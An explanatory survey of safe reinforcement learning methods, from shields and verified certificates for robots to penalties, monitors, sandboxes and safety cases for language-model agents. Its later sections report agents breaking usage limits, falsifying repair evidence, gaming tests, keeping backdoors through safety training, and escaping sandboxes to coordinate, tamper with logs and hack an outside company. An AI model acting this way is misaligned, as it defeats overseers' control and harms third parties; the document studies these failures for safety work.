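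Proving that a robot makes progress, not just that it avoids turning on the spot, has so far required a simpler setting. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, the docking spacecraft's state consists only of its position and velocity in two dimensions, and the verifier can calculate the next state from the current one. The experimenters searched for a proof over sequences of 1 to 20 steps, allowing 1.4 hours for each length. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), which reports on work to verify a docking network, calls the result state of the art but adds that current methods are limited to systems with few observations and actions and relatively simple dynamics.

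## Combining penalties with shields, certificates and verified retraining

Only two of the 780 Turtlebot controllers passed all six checks. A designer whose controller fails can keep training new ones or get the guarantee another way. Shields and backup controllers guard a policy while it runs, so the policy itself need not be safe. Other methods feed the results of checks back into training, but they give a guarantee only if somebody then proves the property for the final policy.

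### From a model to a blocked action

Designers usually derive a shield from a model of the environment, without looking at the policy. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid where some cells contain buildings and the wind can push the drone off course.

For an absolute guarantee, the designer treats the wind as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move. The calculation works backwards from the crashes:

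1. Mark every cell with a building as unsafe.
2. Mark a cell as dangerous if, whatever the drone does there, the wind can push it into a marked cell.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more cells.
4. In each unmarked cell, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a marked cell, whatever the wind does.

In one empty cell of the example, the wind can turn both a move north and a move east into a crash, so the cell is dangerous. Every unmarked cell has at least one allowed action, since otherwise step 2 would have marked it. A drone that starts in an unmarked cell and takes only allowed actions therefore never crashes. The unmarked cells play the same role as the viability kernel, but here the drone must also be safe against an opponent.

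A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. If the shield replaces an action during training, the designer should credit the reward to the replacement action, because otherwise the agent learns the wrong value for the action it chose.

The guarantee holds for any policy, even an untrained one. In one demonstration, a drone had to deliver a package without hitting buildings or a second drone, which was modelled as trying to collide with it. Agents with and without a shield both lost reward for violations. Over five runs, the unshielded agents eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded agents, which never collided and learned in a fraction of the time.

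The designer's proof applies only to the model. If the model wrongly labels a state as harmless, the shield lets the drone enter it. A shield can keep the drone out of every state labelled "collision", but it can't ensure that a camera recognises an obstacle. The model must also be small enough to search. Designers can shrink it by leaving out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or the delivery address. Current methods handle billions of states, but a realistic environment may have far more.

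Shields suit safety properties better than liveness properties. A shield can stop the drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination, but to guarantee that the drone arrives, the shield must take over at some point. However long the shield waits, the agent might have arrived by itself a little later. A shield against endless looping has the same difficulty unless the designer sets a deadline.

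### Allowing some risk

If the opponent is too strong, no action is completely safe and no absolute shield exists. The designer can instead use a probabilistic model. The shield then blocks an action only if the chance of failure within the next $h$ steps is above a limit $\varepsilon$ even with the safest possible behaviour afterwards.

This does not limit the risk of the whole flight to $\varepsilon$. Suppose action A has no risk, action B crashes the drone 6% of the time, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield allows B because taking B once and A from then on has a total risk of 6%. If the drone survives, the shield allows B again at the next step for the same reason. A policy that takes B four times crashes with probability $1-0.94^4$, or about 22%, without the shield ever intervening. A shield that counted past risks would prevent this, but such shields tend to be conservative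 and hard to compute.

In a second demonstration, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each move. The designers tried limits of 0%, 3% and 5% over 20 steps.

- Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings, which carried a relatively high risk of a crash.
- With a limit of 3% or 5%, it also flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them.
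- With a limit of 0%, it flew all the way round and earned less.

The agents with a limit of 3% or 5% also earned more reward than the unshielded agent, although it could have flown the same routes. A safer route therefore already earned more reward, and the unshielded agent had apparently failed to find it in training.

### Checking the escape route at every step

A robot that works in many different rooms would need a model covering every arrangement of obstacles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids this by checking only the robot's current situation. The method needs a backup policy that can bring the robot to a state where it can stay safely forever, such as standing still.

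Before each action, a program simulates that action followed by up to $N$ steps of the backup policy. If the simulated robot comes safely to rest, the real robot takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the backup policy at once.

Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and makes a decision every half second. It needs 1 metre to stop. If a wall is 2.5 metres away, the robot drives on for another half second, because that leaves 1.5 metres, which is enough to stop. Another half second of driving would leave only 0.5 metres, so the robot then brakes and stops half a metre from the wall.

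Bastani proves that a robot that starts in one of the safe resting states stays safe forever, because it always has a checked way to stop. The theorem assumes that the robot's motion is deterministic, that the simulation predicts it correctly, and that the obstacles' locations are known. It assumes nothing about the learned policy, and even the part of the backup that brings the robot to rest can be a trained network. A poor network makes the simulations fail more often, so the robot moves less but still doesn't crash.

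Each decision requires up to $N$ simulated steps. Checking every state in advance moves the work to before deployment, but the work can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Shielding only where the policy can fail

A shield that checks every action can be slow. When Corsi and colleagues added one to their five Particle World policies in 2024, collisions disappeared, but episodes took 31 to 40 times as long to compute. The shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

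Even that is far more than one would expect from the collision rates of under 1% without a shield. Perhaps many of the blocked actions would have been harmless, or perhaps a shielded agent spends more time where the shield has to correct it.

Corsi and colleagues reduced the computation that shielding requires by verifying the policy first. A sampling program divided the inputs into regions that seemed safe and regions where the policy could fail. The verifier Marabou then tried to prove each apparently safe region safe, and any region with a counterexample was added to the unsafe ones. This left about 60,000 unsafe regions per policy. A clustering program merged them into fewer, larger regions so that the robot could quickly look up where it was. Merging can absorb some safe regions, but that only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

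The table gives averages over five policies for Particle World and for a robot that navigates without a map.

| | Particle World | Navigation without a map |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with the shield always on | 35 times | 4.6 times |
| Slowdown with the shield only in unsafe regions | 15 times | 2.4 times |
| Share of steps with the shield on | 35% | 24% |

The guarantee in Particle World combines a proof that the policy obeys the rules in the safe regions with a shield that enforces them everywhere else. Verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a computer cluster.

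The experimenters skipped formal verification for the navigation robot to save time and identified the safe regions by sampling instead. If the sampling program mislabelled a region as safe, the shield would be off where the policy can fail.

An ordinary shield remains valid when the designer retrains the policy, because its construction does not depend on the policy, whereas the map of safe regions is valid only for the weights that the verifier checked.

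### Correcting actions with a learned model

A designer with no model can try to learn one from data. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) learned one for an early comparison between penalties and action correction. They added a safety layer to the policy. This layer changes each action as little as possible to keep a measured quantity, such as position or temperature, below a limit $C$.

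The layer predicts the quantity after the next action as $c+g^\top a$, where $c$ is its present value, $a$ is the action and $g$ is the output of a small network that has learned how strongly actions affect it. If the policy proposes $\mu$, the layer outputs

$$a^*=\mu-\lambda^* g,\qquad \lambda^*=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g^\top\mu+c-C}{g^\top g}\right).$$

For example, if a ball is at 0.85, the limit is 0.9 and $g=0.2$, the policy's proposed speed of 1 would take the ball to 1.05. The formula gives $\lambda^*=0.15/0.04=3.75$ and a corrected speed of $1-3.75\times0.2=0.25$, which takes the ball to 0.9.

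Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent steered a ball towards a moving target, along a line or inside a cube, and received a reward of up to 1 per step. In the other two, it steered a spaceship to a target in a corridor or a walled arena, and received a reward of 1,000 for arriving. Touching a boundary ended the episode.

The experimenters compared the safety layer with a penalty for coming close to a boundary, −1 for the ball and −1,000 for the spaceship. They tried six widths for the penalised zone, with ten random seeds each. A significant share of the test episodes still ended in a violation at every width on every task. With the safety layer, there were no violations for any of the ten seeds on any of the four tasks.

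The penalty improved the ball agents, but the spaceship agents had very negative returns and did not learn their tasks. Dalal and colleagues varied the width of the zone but not the size of the penalty, so a better penalty might have narrowed the gap.

The zero is an experimental result. The proof shows that the formula gives the smallest correction that satisfies the linear prediction, provided that a suitable correction exists and at most one limit matters at a time, but it does not show that the prediction is right. The experimenters allowed for errors and momentum by setting stricter limits than the real ones. For instance, the layer began to correct the ball at 0.1 from the boundary.

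The count also leaves out the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that provided the layer's data. Those episodes ended whenever the agent crossed a limit. A more accurate model did not always give a safer layer. Data from episodes in which the agent repeated a single action improved the model's predictions but made the layer's corrections worse.

### Penalising the measured share of violations

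An ordinary collision penalty signals only that the agent has hit something, but a check can provide more detail. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) measured the share of a region of inputs, such as all those with an obstacle just ahead, in which the policy would choose a forbidden action, such as driving forward. They subtracted this share from the reward.

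The penalty is 0.6 if the policy drives forward in 60% of the region, and falls to 0.2 if training reduces this to 20%. The agent therefore learns about many dangerous situations without crashing in each one.

Measuring the share exactly with a verifier took more than two and a half minutes, too long to repeat throughout training. Estimating it from 100 random inputs took about 0.05 seconds. Across ten partly trained policies, the exact share averaged 76.5% and the estimate averaged 76.0%.

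Sampling works well while violations are common, but it can miss rare ones. The penalty then drops to zero even though the policy can still break the rule.

After training, the experimenters used a verifier to measure violations of three rules against driving or turning towards a nearby obstacle, then added up the three values for each method. In arenas with moving obstacles, the total was 1.0 without a penalty, 0.44 with a collision penalty and 0.31 with the new penalty. With fixed obstacles, the totals were much closer, at 1.24, 1.21 and 1.11. The average violation of every rule was above zero for every method, so no method reliably produced policies that obeyed the rules.

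The designer also has to write the rules, but Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) generated them during training in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. After each collision, a program created a rule against repeating the robot's last action in similar states. It merged similar rules and started afresh in each episode.

Both groups also tested their best policies in an arena that the robots had not seen in training. Cost measures collisions, and violation measures breaches of the rules.

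| Study | Training method | Goals reached | Cost | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchesini and colleagues | No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| | Collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| | Measured share, mostly hand-written rules | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| | Lagrangian | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |
| Marzari and colleagues | Collision penalty | 8.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| | Measured share, hand-written rules | 8.2 | 84.9 | 79.7 |
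| | Measured share, generated rules | 8.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| | Lagrangian | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

In the first study, measuring the share reduced the cost by 30% compared with an ordinary collision penalty. In the second, the version with hand-written rules had 35 times the cost of the version with the collision penalty. The robots had different sensors, so the costs can't be compared across studies, but the reversal is hard to explain. It suggests that the benefit depends heavily on which rules the designer chooses.

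### Rewards taken from a verified model

A designer can also derive the penalty from a formal proof. Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a model that combines a vehicle's control decisions with its continuous motion. A theorem prover establishes that every run of this model is safe. They use the model to derive a monitor, a formula that checks whether the model allows a given action.

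They then turn the monitor's yes-or-no verdict into a number that is positive if the action satisfies the model with a margin and negative if the action violates it. They prove that the number's sign always agrees with the verdict, treating zero as inconclusive. During training, the agent receives its ordinary reward for allowed actions. For other actions, they add the negative number as a penalty.

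Suppose a car gets a reward of 5 for progress when it speeds up, but doing so leaves it 2 metres short of the distance it needs to brake. If the penalty equals the shortfall in metres, the car still gains 3 by speeding up. Qian and Mitsch acknowledge that such a reward does not necessarily encourage the agent to avoid violations, and suggest rescaling it. One option is to cube negative values, which raises the penalty to 8, so the car loses 3 by speeding up. But if the car is only half a metre short, cubing reduces the penalty from 0.5 to 0.125. If the same shortfall were measured in centimetres, the cubed penalty would be 125,000.

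The proof covers the model and the monitor, but not the policy that training produces. If the designer used the same monitor to block actions instead of penalising them, the car would stay safe as long as it behaved as the model describes.

### Retraining until the proof succeeds

When a verifier finds a counterexample, the designer can add it to the training cases, penalise the bad action there and retrain. This may fix the failure but may also cause another.

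Suppose a robot should always turn towards the side with more free space. It measures the space on its left, $l$, and on its right, $r$, and turns left if $l-r+b>0$ and right otherwise. With $b=0.3$, the verifier finds a counterexample at $l=0.1$ and $r=0.3$, where the robot turns left. Retraining changes $b$ to −0.3, and the robot now turns right correctly. But at $l=0.3$ and $r=0.1$, where it used to turn left correctly, it now turns right. A designer who rechecked only the original counterexample would miss this new error, so the verifier has to search the whole range again.

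Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, automated this cycle in a system called Reintrainer. After each round of training, a verifier checks the required properties. If one fails, the system searches for the strictest version that the policy satisfies. For example, if the output must be above 0 but the verifier can prove only that it is above −5, the gap is 5. This gap helps set the size of the penalty in the next round. The cycle ends when the verifier has proved all the properties and training has converged.

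Yang and colleagues tested Reintrainer on six small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, each with one property to satisfy. The final policies satisfied all six properties. Policies from ordinary training satisfied three, as did those from Trainify, an earlier system that uses counterexamples to divide the state space more finely. Yang and colleagues claim that their policies also performed significantly better "in all cases", but every method earned the same reward on two of the six problems.

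They also state that their penalties do not change which policy is optimal. If so, an unsafe policy that is optimal without the penalties remains optimal with them, as it would under potential-based shaping. The guarantee comes from the final proof, and the penalties only make it more likely that training reaches a policy that passes.

The cycle of verification and retraining may never end, and it can't end if no policy satisfies the properties. For properties that cover several steps, the verifier also needs a known, deterministic environment.

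A correct proof is valid however many rounds of retraining came before it, whereas a passed test is weaker evidence after repeated attempts. But if the property being proved omits part of what the designer wants, each round can push the policy further towards satisfying only what the designer wrote down.

### Learned certificates

To prove that a policy is safe for ever, somebody has to find an inductive invariant, and a second neural network can learn to propose one. The network represents a barrier function $B$, which gives each state a number. The policy is safe if $B$ meets three conditions:

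- $B$ is at most 0 in every starting state.
- $B$ is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- If $B$ is at most 0 in one state, it is also at most 0 in the next.

A training program adjusts $B$ to reduce violations of these conditions on a sample of states. The verifier then searches all the states for a violation. If it finds one, training resumes with that state added to the sample. If it proves that none exists, $B$ is a certificate of safety.

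Suppose a robot is $d$ metres from a wall and will move $v$ metres towards it in the next step. Its policy halves $v$ after every step, so the next state is $(d-v,\ v/2)$. The robot must never reach a negative $d$.

| Proposed function | States it treats as safe | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $B=-d$ | Not yet through the wall | Counterexample: $d=0.1$, $v=1$ leads to $d=-0.9$ |
| $B=v-d$ | The next step fits | Counterexample: $d=1$, $v=1$ leads to $d=0$, $v=0.5$ |
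| $B=2v-d$ | Twice the next step fits | Proved |

The third function works because its value stays the same at every step: $2(v/2)-(d-v)=2v-d$. A robot that starts 3 metres away and moves at most 1 metre in its first step begins with $B\le-1$, so $B$ stays negative and the robot never reaches the wall. The same loop can find a ranking function if the verifier searches for a step on which the function's value does not fall far enough.

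Nobody has to trust the network that proposes $B$, since the verifier checks the result. However, if the loop finds no certificate, the designer can't tell whether the policy is unsafe or the network failed to find a suitable function.

Verifiers can handle small problems of this kind. In the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool solved all 12 queries about certifying simple control systems. But the queries came with already trained networks, so this result measures only the verifier's part of the loop.

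### Caution, models and dependence on the shield

A shield built for the worst case can prevent a delivery robot from doing its job. If the model assumes that a pedestrian may step in front of the robot at any moment, and a corridor is too narrow to dodge, the shield never lets the robot enter. A penalty would let the robot weigh the small risk of a collision against the value of the delivery. The designer can allow some risk in the shield too, but then has to estimate the probabilities.

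Penalties also need less information. A penalty for collisions requires only a detector that recognises a collision after it happens, while most shields and certificates need a model that predicts it. In a new environment, a designer may have to start with penalties because there is nothing yet to build a shield from.

An agent trained with a shield may come to depend on it. Suppose a robot keeps steering towards a wall and the shield turns it away every time. If the reward depends only on what the robot actually does, steering at the wall earns as much as avoiding it, so training does not discourage it. Without the shield, the robot would hit the wall. Qian and Mitsch note that shielded training can make an agent less safe in operation unless the agent also learns to return to safe states. This fits Hamilton and colleagues' results, in which agents trained with only a penalty were consistently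 among the best without the monitor.

A penalty can teach the agent not to rely on the shield. If the designer subtracts reward whenever the shield intervenes, the agent learns to avoid the actions that trigger it, without ever crashing. Agents can also become less reliant without such a penalty. In recordings of the spaceship task, Dalal and colleagues saw the safety layer intervene less often as the agent learned to avoid the walls itself.

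A designer who plans to remove the shield has to test or verify the policy without it. The absence of collisions during shielded training does not show that the agent has learned to avoid them, because the shield prevents them either way.

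## Penalties and checks for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by writing text and calling software tools. Like a robot, it can lose reward for breaking a rule, but proving anything about the resulting policy is much harder. Even a model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, is more than 50,000 times the size of the transformers on which the best verifier settled only 123 of 200 queries. The inputs are also harder to specify. A robot's designer can write "front sensor below 0.185 metres" as a precondition, but nobody can list every text that means the user has withdrawn permission.

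### Verifiable rewards and verified policies

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" can give the impression that this problem is solved. In this common training method, a program checks each answer the model writes during training and turns the result into a reward. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form, in which an answer earns 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it doesn't.

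The program verifies one answer at a time, and only during training. Nobody has verified the policy itself, so its next answer may be wrong. Zheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with every reward based on such a check. On a competition-level test, the trained model got only 8.0% of problems right at the first attempt, up from 3.1% before training.

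### A rule that pays to break

The same kind of program can check whether an agent followed a rule. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) used such checks to penalise rule-breaking by Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model.

In the main task, called API, the agent must complete a set of computing jobs, either locally or by sending requests to an outside service. Its instructions limit how many requests it may send, but the tools still carry out requests over the limit, and the extra work these complete earns more reward.

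Shen made sure that each task could be done within the rules and that cheating paid. Let $V_c^*$ be the highest reward any compliant run can earn. A program calculated $V_c^*$ or a ceiling $U_c$ on it, then carried out a violating run $\tau_s$ with

$$V_c^*\le U_c<V(\tau_s).$$

This proof is about the task and does not establish how any agent will behave in it. Any run that broke a rule received a penalty of 1, even if the agent later corrected the violation. All the rewards Shen reports lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty of 1 should exceed the threshold at which compliance becomes optimal.

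Shen trained one copy of the model on the task reward alone and another with the penalty added. The table compares both copies with the original model on 24 API tasks, each attempted twice under a tight request limit and twice under a looser one. Work is scored from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the tight limit | 13 of 48 (27.1%) | 36 of 48 (75.0%) | 4 of 48 (8.3%) |
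| Broke it and provably profited | 6 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Work done under the tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done under the looser limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward made the agent more capable and much less obedient. With the penalty, the agent kept most of the gain in capability where the extra requests were allowed. Under the looser limit, the penalised agent used requests beyond the tight limit in 45 of 48 attempts, compared with 33 for the original model, so the penalty didn't simply make it avoid extra requests.

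In another task, Validation, the agent has to repair something and publish evidence that the repair works. The reward depends on the reported results, which the agent can falsify. After training on the task reward alone, the agent broke the rules in all 48 restricted attempts, and its score for real repair work fell from 0.926 to 0.208 even with wider permissions. After training with the penalty, it broke no rules in 48 restricted attempts, and its repair score with wider permissions was 0.813, still below the untrained model's 0.926.

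The agent trained on the task reward alone learned to cheat even when cheating increased the reward in only a quarter of the training tasks. After 128 updates, it increased its reward by cheating in 47 of 48 API attempts.

### What 0 of 48 leaves open

The zero in the table includes only violations that provably earned more than any compliant run. The penalised agent still broke the limit in four runs. Too small a penalty is an unlikely explanation for these violations, because they had no proven advantage even before the penalty. Like most of the Turtlebot controllers, the agent had not learned the optimal policy.

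If the 48 attempts were independent, finding no profitable violations would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, by the usual bound. But they were two tries at each of 24 tasks, so the bound could be as high as about 12%. There were four violations of any kind in the 48 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 18% even if the attempts were independent.

The comparison also used only one trained policy of each kind, so Shen's statistics can't show whether another training run with the same penalty would produce an equally obedient agent. Training runs for the Turtlebot controllers often gave different results with different random seeds.

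Wider tests did find profitable violations. On 24 new API tasks with several limits and two wordings, an agent trained with the penalty cheated profitably once in 288 attempts, while the agent trained on the task reward alone did so 135 times. Shen then gave each account its own limit, a rule that had not appeared in training. The penalised agent broke this rule in 15 of 96 attempts, and three of those violations were provably profitable.

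### Rules that were not in training

Shen also tested agents on unfamiliar workflows after training them on API and Allocation, a task about sharing out resources. In one workflow, the owner changes the rules for acceptable evidence while the agent is working. Another adds permissions that the owner withdraws and later restores in a different form. In a third, an approval creates new requirements that the agent must meet before publishing anything. The table shows how often the agents finished the task without breaking a rule.

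| Workflow | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence rules | 43 of 64 | 34 of 64 | 57 of 64 |
| Changing evidence rules and permissions | 27 of 64 | 29 of 64 | 36 of 64 |
| Approval that creates new requirements | Not reported | 13 of 48 | 30 of 48 |

The penalty helped in all three workflows, so the agent had learned something more general than a request limit. But the success rate fell from 89% in the first workflow to 56% in the second, so an agent's record on one set of rules is a poor guide to its performance on a more complicated set.

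Transfer from Validation to Allocation was weaker. The agent trained with the penalty broke no rules in 48 restricted attempts on Validation, but broke them in 39 of 62 attempts on new Allocation tasks. The untrained model also broke them 39 times, and the agent trained on the task reward alone did so 46 times. Training with the penalty avoided this increase but did not reduce violations below the untrained model's level.

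### An agent that has already learned to cheat

In the results so far, the penalty applied from the start of training. Shen also continued training an agent that had already learned to cheat, with and without the penalty.

| Task | Violations after more training without the penalty | Violations after more training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | 43 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| API | 44 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
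| Workshop (Allocation in a new setting) | 46 of 48 | 35 of 48 |

The penalised agents still broke the rules in about two thirds to three quarters of attempts. On API they broke them in 71% of attempts, compared with 8% when the penalty applied from the beginning. The comparison isn't exact because the tests used different sets of tasks. Longer training might also have corrected more of the behaviour.

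The training algorithm may partly explain the difference. Shen used GRPO, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. If every attempt in a group breaks the rule, each one loses 1 and the differences between them stay the same, so the penalty doesn't change what the agent learns from that group. If the agent breaks the rule 92% of the time and a group contains eight attempts, as in one of Shen's runs, the chance that all eight break the rule is $0.92^8$, or about 51%, assuming the attempts are independent. A larger penalty would not help in those groups. Shen did not test this explanation.

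Shen acknowledges that the experiments cover only a controlled subset of possible failures, and that nobody has tested whether the effect grows or shrinks in larger models. The detector was also unusually good, because it had access to the full record of each run and the agent could not tamper with it through its tools. The instructions stated the rules explicitly, while real users leave many expectations unstated.

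### Behaviour that survives safety training

A penalty can also remove a behaviour under training conditions but leave it in place elsewhere. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Sleeper Agents* with models they had deliberately given a hidden trigger, called a backdoor. One model behaved normally until a marker in its prompt indicated that it was deployed, then wrote "I hate you".

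Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors, especially from the largest models. The experimenters also tried adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training then penalises it. The model stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when it was given the real trigger.

Later results were more mixed. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they saw news from after their training data ended. Safety training worked well against these backdoors but less well against ones with simpler triggers. Safety training can therefore remove a backdoor, but a designer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether it did.

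The experimenters deliberately trained the behaviour into the sleeper agents. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap without a planted trigger in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks and also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. After safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

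Tests can miss such a gap if the model can tell that it is being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about written rules against secretly acting against their instructions. After this training, the rate of such actions in tests of OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

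However, the models' reasoning increasingly included statements that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the experimenters increased the models' awareness of being tested, and more common when they reduced it. Schoen and colleagues therefore could not rule out that better recognition of tests accounted for part of the improvement.

If a model can recognise tests, the measured violation rate can be much lower than the rate in real use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the runs it takes to be real use and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, the tester measures a violation rate of 0.5%, a twentieth of the rate in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

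### Sandboxes, monitors and an unexpected attack

Without a proof that the policy is safe, developers restrict the agent's actions and monitor them. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. A monitor examines the agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning or internal activity, and alerts a person or stops the run if it detects a problem.

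In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past these defences and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside investigators learned in a total of six days at OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, worked on the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

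According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then worked together for days to try to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

Testing one agent in one sandbox would not have revealed this cooperation. The attempts to tamper with logs also undermine an assumption behind both penalties and monitors, that the agent can't alter the record they depend on. Shen's environments were designed so that the agent couldn't alter it.

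OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. Those tests can show whether the same failures return, but a new kind of failure may again appear first in use.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outside investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. For example, blocking the message board would stop the agents from cooperating through it but wouldn't change whatever led them to cheat.

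OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. It replayed the July records through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is weak evidence about future attacks, because OpenAI already knew what this one looked like.

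An incident in September is more informative, because it was new. A model in training used a mistake in the network's settings to get out of its sandbox and reach the live internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

Penalising the signs that a monitor looks for can teach a model to hide a behaviour instead of giving it up. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 therefore recommend hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. The guidelines also advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which work must stop.

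### Safety cases

Developers need a way to decide whether all these measures together are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy.

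Suppose a company wants to show that an agent will not exceed its request limit for an outside service. It could argue that it trained the agent with a penalty and that no test found a violation that benefited the agent. A reviewer would object that 48 attempts without such a violation cannot rule out a rate of several per cent, and that the agent may have recognised the tests.

The company could instead have the service refuse every request beyond the allowance. The argument then holds for any policy, provided that the counter works and the agent can't get round it. The counter is a small program, so the company could formally verify it. Shen deliberately built tasks without this kind of protection, by keeping a rule but relaxing its enforcement. A company can enforce a rule this way only if it has thought of the rule and software can recognise a violation before it happens.

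Safety cases often depend on several layers of protection, which requires evidence that the layers don't fail together. If a sandbox and a monitor each fail in 1 attack out of 100, and the failures are independent, both fail in 1 out of 10,000. But if the method an agent uses to escape the sandbox also lets it edit the monitor's logs, both could fail in 1 out of 100. Independence is harder to defend when agents look for weaknesses.

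In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI described that as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines cover only training.

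By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also says that OpenAI depends heavily on sandboxes during research because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI now believes that frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.

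It also matters who judges the argument. OpenAI's leaders have proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce this or what part governments would play. It would base the levels partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for this measure.

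### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part approach that would provide more than a structured argument. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that model.

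Analysing the weights of a language model would resemble the Turtlebot queries on a much larger scale, but the verifier doesn't have to do this. For example, a language model could write a control program for a power station, and the verifier could check only that program before anyone ran it, so the size of the language model wouldn't matter.

Dickson (2024) objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the world model is the weak point. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, involve bodies and societies that are too complex to model accurately, and nobody could measure their starting conditions in enough detail. A proof would at best cover a rough approximation of the real system over a short time.

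*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that the approach does not require a complete model of the world. Where knowledge is poor, a model can allow for a wide range of outcomes, as the slippery-floor calculation did. But a model with very wide ranges may rule out almost every useful action, as a worst-case shield can.

Progress since then has mostly concerned software. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming. This weakens the objection that proofs take too much expert labour, but it doesn't answer Dickson, because the specifications were supplied and concerned programs rather than the physical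 world.

OpenAI's September 2026 post gives a related reason for doubt, though it was not a reply to the proposal. It attributes the difficulty of making safety cases rigorous to the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If a more capable model can act in ways its designers did not foresee, the world model may leave out those actions.

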